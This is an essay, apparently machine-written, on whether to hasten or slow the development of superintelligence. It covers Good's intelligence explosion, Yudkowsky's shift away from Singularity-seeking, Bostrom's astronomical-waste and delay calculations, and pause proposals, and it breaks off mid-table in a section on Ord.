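# How fast to build advanced AI: hastening the Singularity or slowing down, and why speed is a moral choice

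## What it means to choose a pace

The debate about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is about how soon humanity should build machines more intelligent than itself. Some people want such machines as early as possible because people are dying of diseases that the machines might cure. Others want to slow down deliberately, or stop, because the machines might kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. For decades this was mostly an argument among philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers. It became a practical question in 2026, when AI companies paused some of their training.

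### Superintelligence, the explosion and the Singularity

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom excludes Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, because it could do only one thing. He also excludes large companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual could, but they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect, and they are worse than a person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. A superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, since the definition doesn't specify a material.

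The usual route to superintelligence in this literature is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, each faster than the last. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity would also beat them at designing machines, including its own successor. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good wanted it built early, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

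Whether the loop leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much faster each machine works than its predecessor and how much harder each new improvement is to find. Suppose the first AI system needs twelve months to build a successor that works twice as fast, and every later system also doubles the speed.

- If the next improvement is no harder than the last, the following steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. The whole endless series fits inside two years.
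- If each improvement is twice as hard as the one before, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel, and every step takes twelve months.
- If each is three times as hard, the steps take twelve months, then eighteen, then twenty-seven, and the loop dies down.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows for a similar range of outcomes: an explosion, a simple multiplication of the speed of progress, or gains that quickly fizzle out.

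More recent writers define an intelligence explosion by calendar time. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 summary by the research institute GovAI, reserves the term for a period in which years of AI progress take months or less. The paper it summarizes is by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others, some of them at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Only thousands of people now do research and development (R&D) on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The argument is that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, because software is easy to copy. According to the summary, the evidence that this would overcome diminishing returns is preliminary.

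The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which self-improving machine intelligence makes technical change too fast for humans to predict or control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of human history approaching a singularity, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. He thought this intelligence might come from computer programs, networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

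Human researchers could in principle build a superintelligence step by step over a century, without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom doubted in 2003 that it would happen this way. He thought that reaching human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and that the final stretch might take days rather than years. If he was right, people would have very little control over the pace once that stretch began, so they would have to choose it earlier.

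### What pace measures, and what can change it

"Pace" can refer to the growth of the inputs to AI, the growth of what the systems can do, or the spread of the systems through society. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse divide the growth of capabilities into three drivers and give their rates as of early 2025. The raw computing power used in notable frontier training runs, the long computations in which models learn from data, had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at greater length, added roughly another factor of three a year, by Anthropic's informal estimate. Together, they write, these have the same effect as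 training computation growing more than thirtyfold a year. These estimates are uncertain; for 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval on the growth of computing power runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

Even if these figures are rough, the breakdown matters for anyone who wants to change the speed. If a government froze the size of the largest training run, computing power would stop contributing its factor of 4.5, but the other two factors would remain. On the figures above, a run of the frozen size would after one year do the work of a run nine times larger today, and after two years, eighty-one times larger. The freeze would probably slow progress more than this suggests, because researchers may need large runs to discover better algorithms, but capabilities would clearly still grow. A cap on the size of a run also doesn't limit the number of runs, so a company could do a great many experiments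 just below the cap. Limiting the total supply of computing power, through chips and data centres, would restrict both the size and the number of runs, but it would also affect everyone who uses the same chips for something else.

Using AI to do AI research is how Good's loop would close. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems did 26% of its internal AI R&D with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. GovAI cites both reports, but both are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI R&D, and notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Limiting the pace of this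 automation would first require a way to measure it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the full paper behind GovAI's summary, suggests more oversight of data centres that do automated R&D and an option to pause specific workloads, which is much narrower than halting a company. The summary also mentions a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which would restrict the output and let companies decide which inputs to cut.

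The remaining way to control the pace is to withhold models from the public, which probably does the least to slow capabilities because the company can still use a withheld model to help develop the next one. Withholding a model protects people from accidents and misuse while the company tests it, but the company loses revenue and everyone else goes without the model.

How fast AI capabilities advance and how fast they are deployed should be considered separately. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone could just as coherently favor slow progress at the frontier and rapid deployment of existing systems.

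Research has a direction as well as a pace. Two countries might use the same amount of computing power, one to build ever more capable general systems and the other to develop treatments for neglected diseases or to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* treats this kind of steering separately from pacing. The tools it lists for steering are tax incentives, allocations of computing power, prizes, and advance commitments to buy products that don't exist yet. Someone who tracked only the most capable model would see such steering as a slowdown, even if the total amount of research hadn't changed.

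A pace is also fast or slow relative to how quickly people and institutions can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In that decade, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The difficulty arises because people and institutions do not speed up with the technology. If everything sped up equally, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the same history would just happen faster. Instead, it would be as if a century of inventions arrived on schedule but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They do not claim that the faster world would be worse than the ordinary one, only that decisions would struggle to keep up. Their argument implies, though they put it differently, that a society could also ease the problem by making its courts, legislatures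 and regulators quicker.

### The range of stances

People who disagree about pace hold positions that run roughly from hastening to prohibition.

| Stance | What it asks for | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Hasten | Bring superintelligence about sooner than it would otherwise come | When superintelligence arrives |
| Let competition decide | Add neither push nor brake; rivalry and technical difficulty set the speed | No set end |
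| Pace | Keep going, but no faster than some chosen speed | When the risks no longer call for a limit |
| Pause | Halt some training or deployment | On a date, or once a condition holds |
| Prohibit | Ban the building of superintelligence | No date; only if stated conditions hold |

People who want to hasten superintelligence and people who leave its pace to competition can act the same way for different reasons. Those who want to hasten it treat its early arrival as a moral aim, a stance called Singularity-seeking here, while those who trust competition may not care when it arrives. People can also want both speed and caution. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

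Pacing, pausing and prohibiting are all forms of deliberate slowing, the view that AI capabilities should advance more slowly than they would if only competition and technical difficulty set the speed. The three can overlap, since a pause is effectively a prohibition if nobody can ever meet the condition for ending it. People can also call for preparing to pace AI. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination. Someone could support building that capacity without wanting to slow down yet.

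### Who counts when a benefit comes late

The cost of delay is the lives, welfare or future value lost because a benefit arrives later. Its size depends heavily on whose losses we count. On the person-affecting view, as used here, only effects on people who already exist count. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people counts, including those who will exist only if we make a particular choice.

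A small example shows how the two can disagree about a ten-year delay. Bostrom says that disease, ageing and other misfortunes now kill 170,000 people a day. Over ten years that comes to about 620 million people, or nearly 8 in every 100 now alive. Suppose the world is a village of 100 people, and a successful superintelligence would give everyone then living a very long and healthy life. If the villagers launch it today, it has a 5% chance of killing them all. If they spend ten years on safety research first, the chance falls to 1%, but eight of them die while they wait.

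Launching today gives the long life to 95 of the 100, on average. Waiting gives it to 99% of the remaining 92, or about 91, so launching today is better on the person-affecting view. If we also count 10,000 people who will be born in later centuries only if the village survives, an average of 9,500 of them will be born if the villagers launch today and 9,900 if they wait. On the impersonal view, waiting is better because the 400 extra future lives outweigh the loss of the long life for about 4 present people.

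The risk figures are invented, and with different ones the two views would agree. If launching today carried a 15% risk, only 85 of the present villagers could expect the long life, and both views would favor waiting. If ten years of research didn't reduce the risk at all, both would favor launching. They conflict when waiting reduces the risk, but not enough to make up for the ordinary deaths in the meantime. Two people can also share an ethical view but disagree about timing because they expect different results from the research.

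The village example leaves out the children who would be born during the ten years of waiting. The person-affecting view excludes them from today's decision because they do not exist yet, even though they would be as real as anybody else by the later launch date.

A person can combine the two views. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 analysis, adopts the person-affecting view throughout, but in a discussion of it on the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct. He thought it might be part of a more complicated ethical view and was worth examining separately for that reason.

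### When a speed is a moral choice

A speed is a moral choice when someone can change it, the alternatives affect other people, and those people have claims on whoever chooses. Many speeds matter to people without being moral choices. Nobody is to blame for how fast continents drift, for example, because nobody can change it.

No single person or body controls the pace of AI. A company may be able to slow itself without slowing the field, and a group of governments may be able to change the pace when none of its members could alone. Even partial control would matter, because at the death rate above, moving the date by a single year would affect some 62 million people. Some writers deny that anyone can choose the pace, since a rival will carry on regardless. Vinge believed in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban, but he also wrote that "we are the initiators", with the freedom to set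 the initial conditions and so influence how the Singularity comes.

The pace of AI development clearly affects other people, but choosing one is difficult because the same pace can help some people and harm others, sometimes within one family. A woman with a fatal illness may have much to gain from a faster pace, while her healthy daughter could lose decades of life if the launch goes wrong.

Being affected by a choice isn't enough to give someone a claim. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop is worse off, but most people would say she has no grounds for complaint. Does a patient who would have lived if AI had come sooner have a claim to haste, or only a hope? Does someone who faces a 5% chance of death because of another person's project have a right to refuse it? Whether people who may never exist can have claims is an even harder question. A defender of the impersonal view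 might answer that their welfare counts even if they can't have claims. Some would also ask whether AI systems can have claims.

The following cases test each of these conditions. The first is the Singularitarians, a small movement from around the year 2000 whose members wanted the Singularity to come soon.

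## The early Singularitarians and Yudkowsky's change of mind

### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. The Extropians were a circle of technology enthusiasts who wanted to use science to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Under Plus's definition, a Singularitarian could expect the Singularity and do nothing about it, or even dread it.

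Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, made "Singularitarian" a name for activists. He had come across the idea of the Singularity in a book by Vernor Vinge, and he recalls in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, that he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, aged seventeen, he put the essay "Staring into the Singularity" online. In *Sites*, the message announcing it, Yudkowsky (1996) said that it included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

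Four years later, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He excluded anyone who wanted a private Singularity, such as a person who hoped to be the first mind copied into a computer and leave everyone else behind. A Singularitarian had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed starting an AI industry through open-source development. Yudkowsky's announcement of the plan, *SITE* (2000), gave 2010 as the target date if work began soon. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to do the work, and much of the plan became obsolete almost immediately.

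### The case for going fast

The argument in the *Principles* is spread over several sections, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Death and suffering on their present scale are an emergency.
2. An intelligence greater than ours could end all of it, whereas any other remedy deals with one problem at a time.
3. Humanity can't avoid the matter, because sooner or later somebody will build either a superintelligence or a weapon that destroys everyone.
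4. A more intelligent mind will have better values, so it will use its power well.

If all four are true, hastening the Singularity comes before nearly every other good cause. Yudkowsky put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day. Bringing superintelligence forward by a month would bring every cure forward by a month, whereas a doctor who cures one cancer leaves the other cancers, poverty and war. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, a revision of the 1996 essay, Yudkowsky (2001) asks what happens to the doubling of computing speeds once AIs do the research. If Good's feedback loop took hold, the wait for these cures could be short.

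The third premise is about survival. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to lead to a very short war across the whole planet. He wanted superintelligence to come first because an intelligence could at least have a conscience. This gave him a second, independent reason for speed, since someone who doesn't mind dying of old age might still want superintelligence to arrive before nanoweapons.

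Yudkowsky argued that delay wouldn't change humanity's options and would condemn many people now living to die of old age. His four grandparents were all alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. He also thought that a long delay would require coercion, which would drive the key technologies into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists.

For similar reasons he refused to call for a ban on nanotechnology, even though he thought nanotechnology would probably start a war. He wrote that suppressing technologies was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He thought a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for a law against AI, and that technology enthusiasts would only sabotage one another if each tried to suppress the technology they feared. He also doubted his own judgement, since AI hardware might turn out to need nanotechnology.

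The claim that delay wouldn't change the options is false if people learn something useful while they wait, such as how to give a machine good goals. Yudkowsky could overlook this in 1996 because he believed that good goals would come with intelligence.

### Does a smarter mind have better values?

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) describes where this belief came from. Someone had asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, and said that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was obviously false, because he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about when to cooperate, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would necessarily imply "supermorality".

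The chimpanzee example shows that a mind needs some intelligence to reason about ethics, but not that more intelligence makes it want to act ethically. A good con artist understands his victims' hopes and fears better than most of their friends do, and uses that understanding to rob them.

By 1997 Yudkowsky thought he had proved that people should build a superintelligence, an argument he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same and no choice can be wrong, so he could ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on what it is, so they need a superintelligence to find it. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity was either saying that this would be the right thing to do or admitting that nothing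 was right, in which case there could be no objection to building it.

This leaves out the possibility that suffering and death matter a great deal to people but that another kind of mind could understand this perfectly and not care. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a moral truth that would move any mind that discovered it, a 30% chance to nothing mattering at all, and a 30% chance to an indifferent mind being possible. Once the chance that nothing matters drops out, the indifferent mind makes up 30 of the remaining 70 points, or about 43%. If such a mind is possible, building a superintelligence without controlling its goals could be the worst thing anyone ever did. Yudkowsky gave a similar diagnosis in 2008, saying he had assumed, without noticing, that a logic able to compel any mind was the same thing that people mean by "right".

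A philosopher could still defend the premise by arguing, as some do, that there are moral truths and that nobody can fully grasp one without feeling some pull to act on it. The more modest defense in the *Principles* is that nearly everyone in the past was wrong about important questions, so we probably are too, and a smarter mind might correct us. But that is a reason to ask such a mind for advice, not to give it power before knowing what it wants.

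The premise also led Yudkowsky far from his initial concern for dying people. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". In the *Principles* he said that a Singularity certain to exterminate humanity might still be a goal that everyone could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. This was his second choice, well behind a future in which everybody lives and keeps growing. But 150,000 deaths a day can't be a reason to hurry towards an event that kills all six billion people then alive, so anyone who favors such a Singularity needs a different argument, about the value of whatever comes after us.

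### How he came to reject it

Yudkowsky's view first began to shift in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls other enthusiasts saying that defense against nanoweapons would be easy. He replied that attack had beaten defense since 1945, and while arguing he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. Until then he had thought only of individual lives. But he kept his plans and decided that AI had to go "full steam ahead" to arrive before nanotechnology. He had wanted to build AI quickly before he had this reason for it, which ought to lower anyone's confidence in the reason.

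His confidence in the values of a superintelligence gave way more slowly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something designers have to produce, and analyzed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. Yet in the April 2001 revision of the *Principles* he still called it "probably true" that superintelligent means super-ethical, though he said he didn't know whether such ethics would look like kindness to us. Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, date the whole change to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the last and most painful part in 2003. So for a couple of years he worked on how to make AI benevolent while still thinking that a superintelligence would probably be ethical anyway.

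Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he eventually saw he had been avoiding the consequences for six years, and that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalls that his younger self had meant to press on with the best concepts he had, because so many lives depended on it. He now answers that the number of lives at stake doesn't make the problem any easier, and that nobody should build a superintelligence on a best guess, however excellent the "justifications for speed". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later gave the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, a major change from the earlier goal of reaching the Singularity by 2010.

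This was a rule for himself, and other builders were free to ignore it. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made this point in the comments on the post. He thought that making an AI safe would take longer than making the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in arriving sooner with a plan that doesn't lead to a good outcome. Even if Legg was right about who would win, his argument gives a careful group a reason to hurry only if it can give up some caution and still do better than whoever would otherwise come first. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky doubted that any law could delay AI for very long, but by 2025 he had co-written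 a book calling for an international ban.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* takes a less flattering view of this history. It argues that a dramatic and confident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage, and that the older beliefs turned out to be wrong. This is a fair reason to be wary of his later certainty that superintelligence will end in disaster. But it gives little support to the belief he abandoned, that intelligence implies good values, because anyone can check that claim for themselves.

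### Joy, Kurzweil and Goertzel on relinquishment and delay

In April 2000, a few months after the *Principles*, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He shared Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology and also feared genetic engineering and robotics, because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. But he drew the opposite conclusion and called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

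Joy's main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before most countries banned them by treaty. This shows that governments can renounce a technology, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons program, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* lists relinquishment in its table of contents with a minus sign next to it.

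The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He accepted narrow limits on particularly dangerous work, but thought broad relinquishment would require something like a totalitarian state and would deprive sick people of cures. His Singularitarianism was gentler than Yudkowsky's. He defined a Singularitarian as anyone who understood the Singularity and had reflected on what it meant for their own life. He expected long exponential trends to produce it around 2045, so there was less need for activists to bring it about. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, found him a humane idealist and agreed that ending death would be good.

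Kurzweil also expected good values because he thought people would merge with their machines, so the new intelligence would be a continuation of humanity and keep its values. This argument doesn't assume that intelligence leads to goodness. But it does require trusting enhanced humans with enormous power, and some people alive today give little reason for that trust.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also believed in the Singularity and wanted it, considered in a 2012 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to delay the Singularity until it is better understood. The Nanny would be an AI system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. Its goals would include not increasing its own intelligence quickly. It would prevent anyone else from building dangerous technologies,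 work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel offered the Nanny as an option worth considering without committing himself to it, and in 2026 he attacked the proposals to pace AI. The obvious difficulty is that people would first have to build a machine that is smarter than they are, obeys its instructions for two centuries and can overrule every government. Anyone who could do that safely would already have solved much of the problem that the delay was meant to allow time for. But the proposal also separates delaying superintelligence from delaying cures for diseases, which Yudkowsky's argument had joined, because a limited AI might be able to provide the cures.

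### What is left of the urgency

Yudkowsky's reasons for changing his mind refute the assumption that a superintelligence will be good, but the daily deaths were still a reason to hurry. As many people died every day in 2003 as in 1996, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted would have been worth just as much to them.

The argument from the death toll also has a respectable history in medicine. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky cites an estimate that slow drug approval by the FDA, the American regulator, prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes between 20,000 and 120,000. By that estimate, caution causes at least four times as many casualties as it prevents. But doctors can withdraw a bad drug once they notice it has harmed some patients, whereas a failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to correct it.

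The argument for building superintelligence before nanoweapons arrive still holds in a weaker form. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rushed superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone and a careful one has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the careful one would arrive only after nanoweapons, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from them. Rushing then gives a 70% chance of survival. If nanoweapons have an 80% chance of killing everyone first, taking care gives only an 18% chance of survival, so rushing is clearly right, even for someone who expects nothing good from intelligence as such. If nanoweapons have a 10% chance, taking care gives 81% and is better. The two options are equal when that chance is about 22%. The argument therefore requires a particular rival danger that is both large and close, and the nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky expected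 has not happened.

Whether the deaths can justify launching sooner depends on whether safety is a matter of degree. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote as if builders either meet a single standard or fail it, in which case no one can use the death toll to decide when to launch. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Tim Tyler objected that there is surely a range of possible outcomes, some better than others. If the risk falls gradually as research goes on, builders face the villagers' trade-off again every year. About 0.9% of the people alive in 2000 died each year, so on the person-affecting view another year of waiting was worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by at least roughly 0.9 percentage points.

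## Bostrom's 2003 argument about delay and the far future

The break-even of 0.9 percentage points a year covers only people who are already alive. If we also count everyone who could live later, the loss from waiting seems far greater, because the future could hold vastly more people than the present. In *Astronomical Waste*, published in *Utilitas*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives are lost with each second of waiting. He then argued that the same numbers are a reason to put safety before speed.

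### Lives lost per second

Stars give off energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people living good lives. Until such a civilization spreads through space, nearly all of that energy goes to waste. If the spread starts a year later, a year's worth of starlight is permanently lost.

To estimate the loss, Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed it contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. The number of people each star could support depends on whether they are biological or simulated on computers.

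- For biological humans, Bostrom supposes that ten billion could live around an average star, which makes 10²³ people at any one time. If each lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay loses more than 10¹³ lives.
- For minds running on computers, he supposes that the machinery around one star could do 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷. Each star then supports 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so every second of delay loses about 10²⁹ lives.

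Bostrom set aside a larger estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumed that a civilization could put all of the lost energy to productive use. The exact numbers didn't matter to him as long as they were huge. Even by the biological estimate, which doesn't assume that computers can be conscious, each second of delay loses more than a thousand times as many potential lives as there are people alive today.

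A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, would therefore seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. Colonizing space one second sooner would create at least ten trillion lives, far more good than any ordinary charity could do. Bostrom thought that many other people should agree, as long as they believe that a good life matters no less when many others exist or when it comes later. They must also assume that these lives would be worth living, which he called a weak assumption because people commonly think this of present lives.

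### Why safety comes first

The case for hurrying leaves out the chance that humanity never colonizes space. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a catastrophe would lose all the later years, whereas a delay loses only as many years as it lasts.

Suppose that the future lasts T years, that each year is worth the same amount v, and that humanity has a chance P of avoiding catastrophe. Starting now is worth P × v × T on average. Waiting d years to improve the chance by one percentage point is worth (P + 0.01) × v × (T − d). The two are equal when

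d = 0.01 × T / (P + 0.01).

The acceptable delay is about 1% of the length of the future if P is close to 1, and about 2% if P is about a half. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of one billion is 10 million, so Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The value of a year, v, cancels out of the result, so whether a second of delay loses 10¹³ lives or 10²⁹ makes no difference. A larger figure makes losing a year and losing the future worse in the same proportion. Only the length of the future relative to the length of the delay matters. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that a typical species lasts about a million years and that the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion.

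| Length of the future | Delay worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |

The top row is close to the person-affecting break-even of 0.9 points a year. Someone who cares only about people now alive treats the future as if it were about 110 years long.

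Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, later calculated more carefully how much of the universe a delay would put out of reach. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything we could send, even light. The region we can still affect contains about 20 billion galaxies and has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses roughly one part in five billion of its volume each year. A million years of delay would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, which Ord says is well supported but not settled. The limits would be different if the expansion stopped accelerating.

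Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, had already rejected "a grand strategy of haste" because he judged delay by the share of our potential that we lose. Each year of delay loses one part in five billion, or about three galaxies. At that rate, a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk would justify waiting 50 million years, and a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by two in a billion. On the person-affecting view, the same ten-year delay has to lower the risk by about nine percentage points, some 45 million times as much.

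According to *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, later writers such as Carl Shulman and Gwern Branwen usually use the phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of never expanding into space, rather than the cost of expanding late. Bostrom was more worried about the first of these losses.

### What people now alive stand to lose

Bostrom accepted that the conclusion changes for someone with a person-affecting view. His version of that view is broader than the one defined here because it includes obligations to people who will exist later. But he argued in a footnote that including them makes almost no practical difference. Any choice that changes the far future also changes which sperm fertilizes which egg, so different people are born. Hardly anyone in the future could then say that our choice had made their life worse.

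If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 would live to see the colonization of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom thought this made extinction a problem of roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would then be one important cause among several, and people would have to work out where their efforts would do the most good.

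He also thought that some people now alive might last that long, if a Singularity came soon or doctors learned to reverse ageing. He wrote that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody should be confident enough to put the chance below about 1%. A 1% chance of a billion good years is worth ten million years on average, whereas a person with an ordinary lifespan has about 40 left.

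This assumes that the extra years and resources keep their value. Bostrom admitted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but he thought that longer lives and greater mental powers might not have the diminishing returns that money does. If he was right, a person-affecting utilitarian wants humanity to survive but also wants the new technology to arrive while present people are alive to use it. A utilitarian who counts everyone should always choose safety, but a person-affecting one has to weigh the risk that present people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. Bostrom didn't settle how to weigh these risks in 2003, and modeled the tradeoff in detail only in 2026.

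### Other dangers during the wait

In the same year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom recommended building superintelligence carefully but as soon as possible. This is compatible with his willingness to wait ten million years for a percentage point of safety, because waiting might itself be dangerous.

Bostrom's argument was close to Yudkowsky's case for building superintelligence before nanoweapons. He expected somebody to build superintelligence sooner or later, and thought it could then protect humanity from nanotechnology. If each technology carried a 20% risk, humanity's chance of survival would be 80% with superintelligence first and 64% with nanotechnology first.

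This comparison assumes that superintelligence is equally risky in either order, which may not be true. Bostrom worried that programmers might mistakenly build a machine that turned the Earth into paperclips, or that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. He also thought that a superintelligence with a clearly defined friendly goal would keep that goal, because abandoning it would make it less likely to be achieved. If so, the outcome depends heavily on the work people do before the launch, and extra years of that work could lower the risk.

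Bostrom's two 2003 papers are compatible, but the figure of ten million years applies only if waiting is otherwise safe. On the impersonal view, the main drawback of delaying superintelligence is the chance that another catastrophe, which superintelligence would have prevented, happens first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, cutting the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point justifies about ten years of waiting. If it is 0.01% a year, the same cut justifies about a hundred. Any chance above one in five billion a year matters more than the galaxies lost by waiting, and it is hard to believe that the risk is lower than that in a world with nuclear weapons.

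In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom summarizes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. For example, if a launch today has an 80% chance of going well and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than 0.08 percentage points.

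A discount rate on future welfare shrinks the acceptable delay in the same way. Someone who values welfare 1% less for each year in the future would accept only about one year of delay for each percentage point of reduction in existential risk. Bostrom's figure of ten million years holds only if the annual discount rate is no more than one part in a billion. Ord, like most moral philosophers, refuses to discount welfare merely because it comes later, so he would not shorten the delay for this reason.

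### Ord on bringing the future forward

In *Astronomical Waste*, physics determines when the future ends, so the later we start, the fewer good years there are. In his analysis of progress, Ord considers what happens if humanity's own progress determines the end.

He represents the future as a curve, with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment as the height. The total value of the future is the area under the curve. An advancement slides the whole curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage sooner, and a delay slides it to the right.

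A hypothetical civilization has five centuries left. Life keeps improving, so the centuries are worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units. The table below shows what happens if progress of every kind jumps ahead a century or stalls for a century.

| Trajectory | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | 150 |
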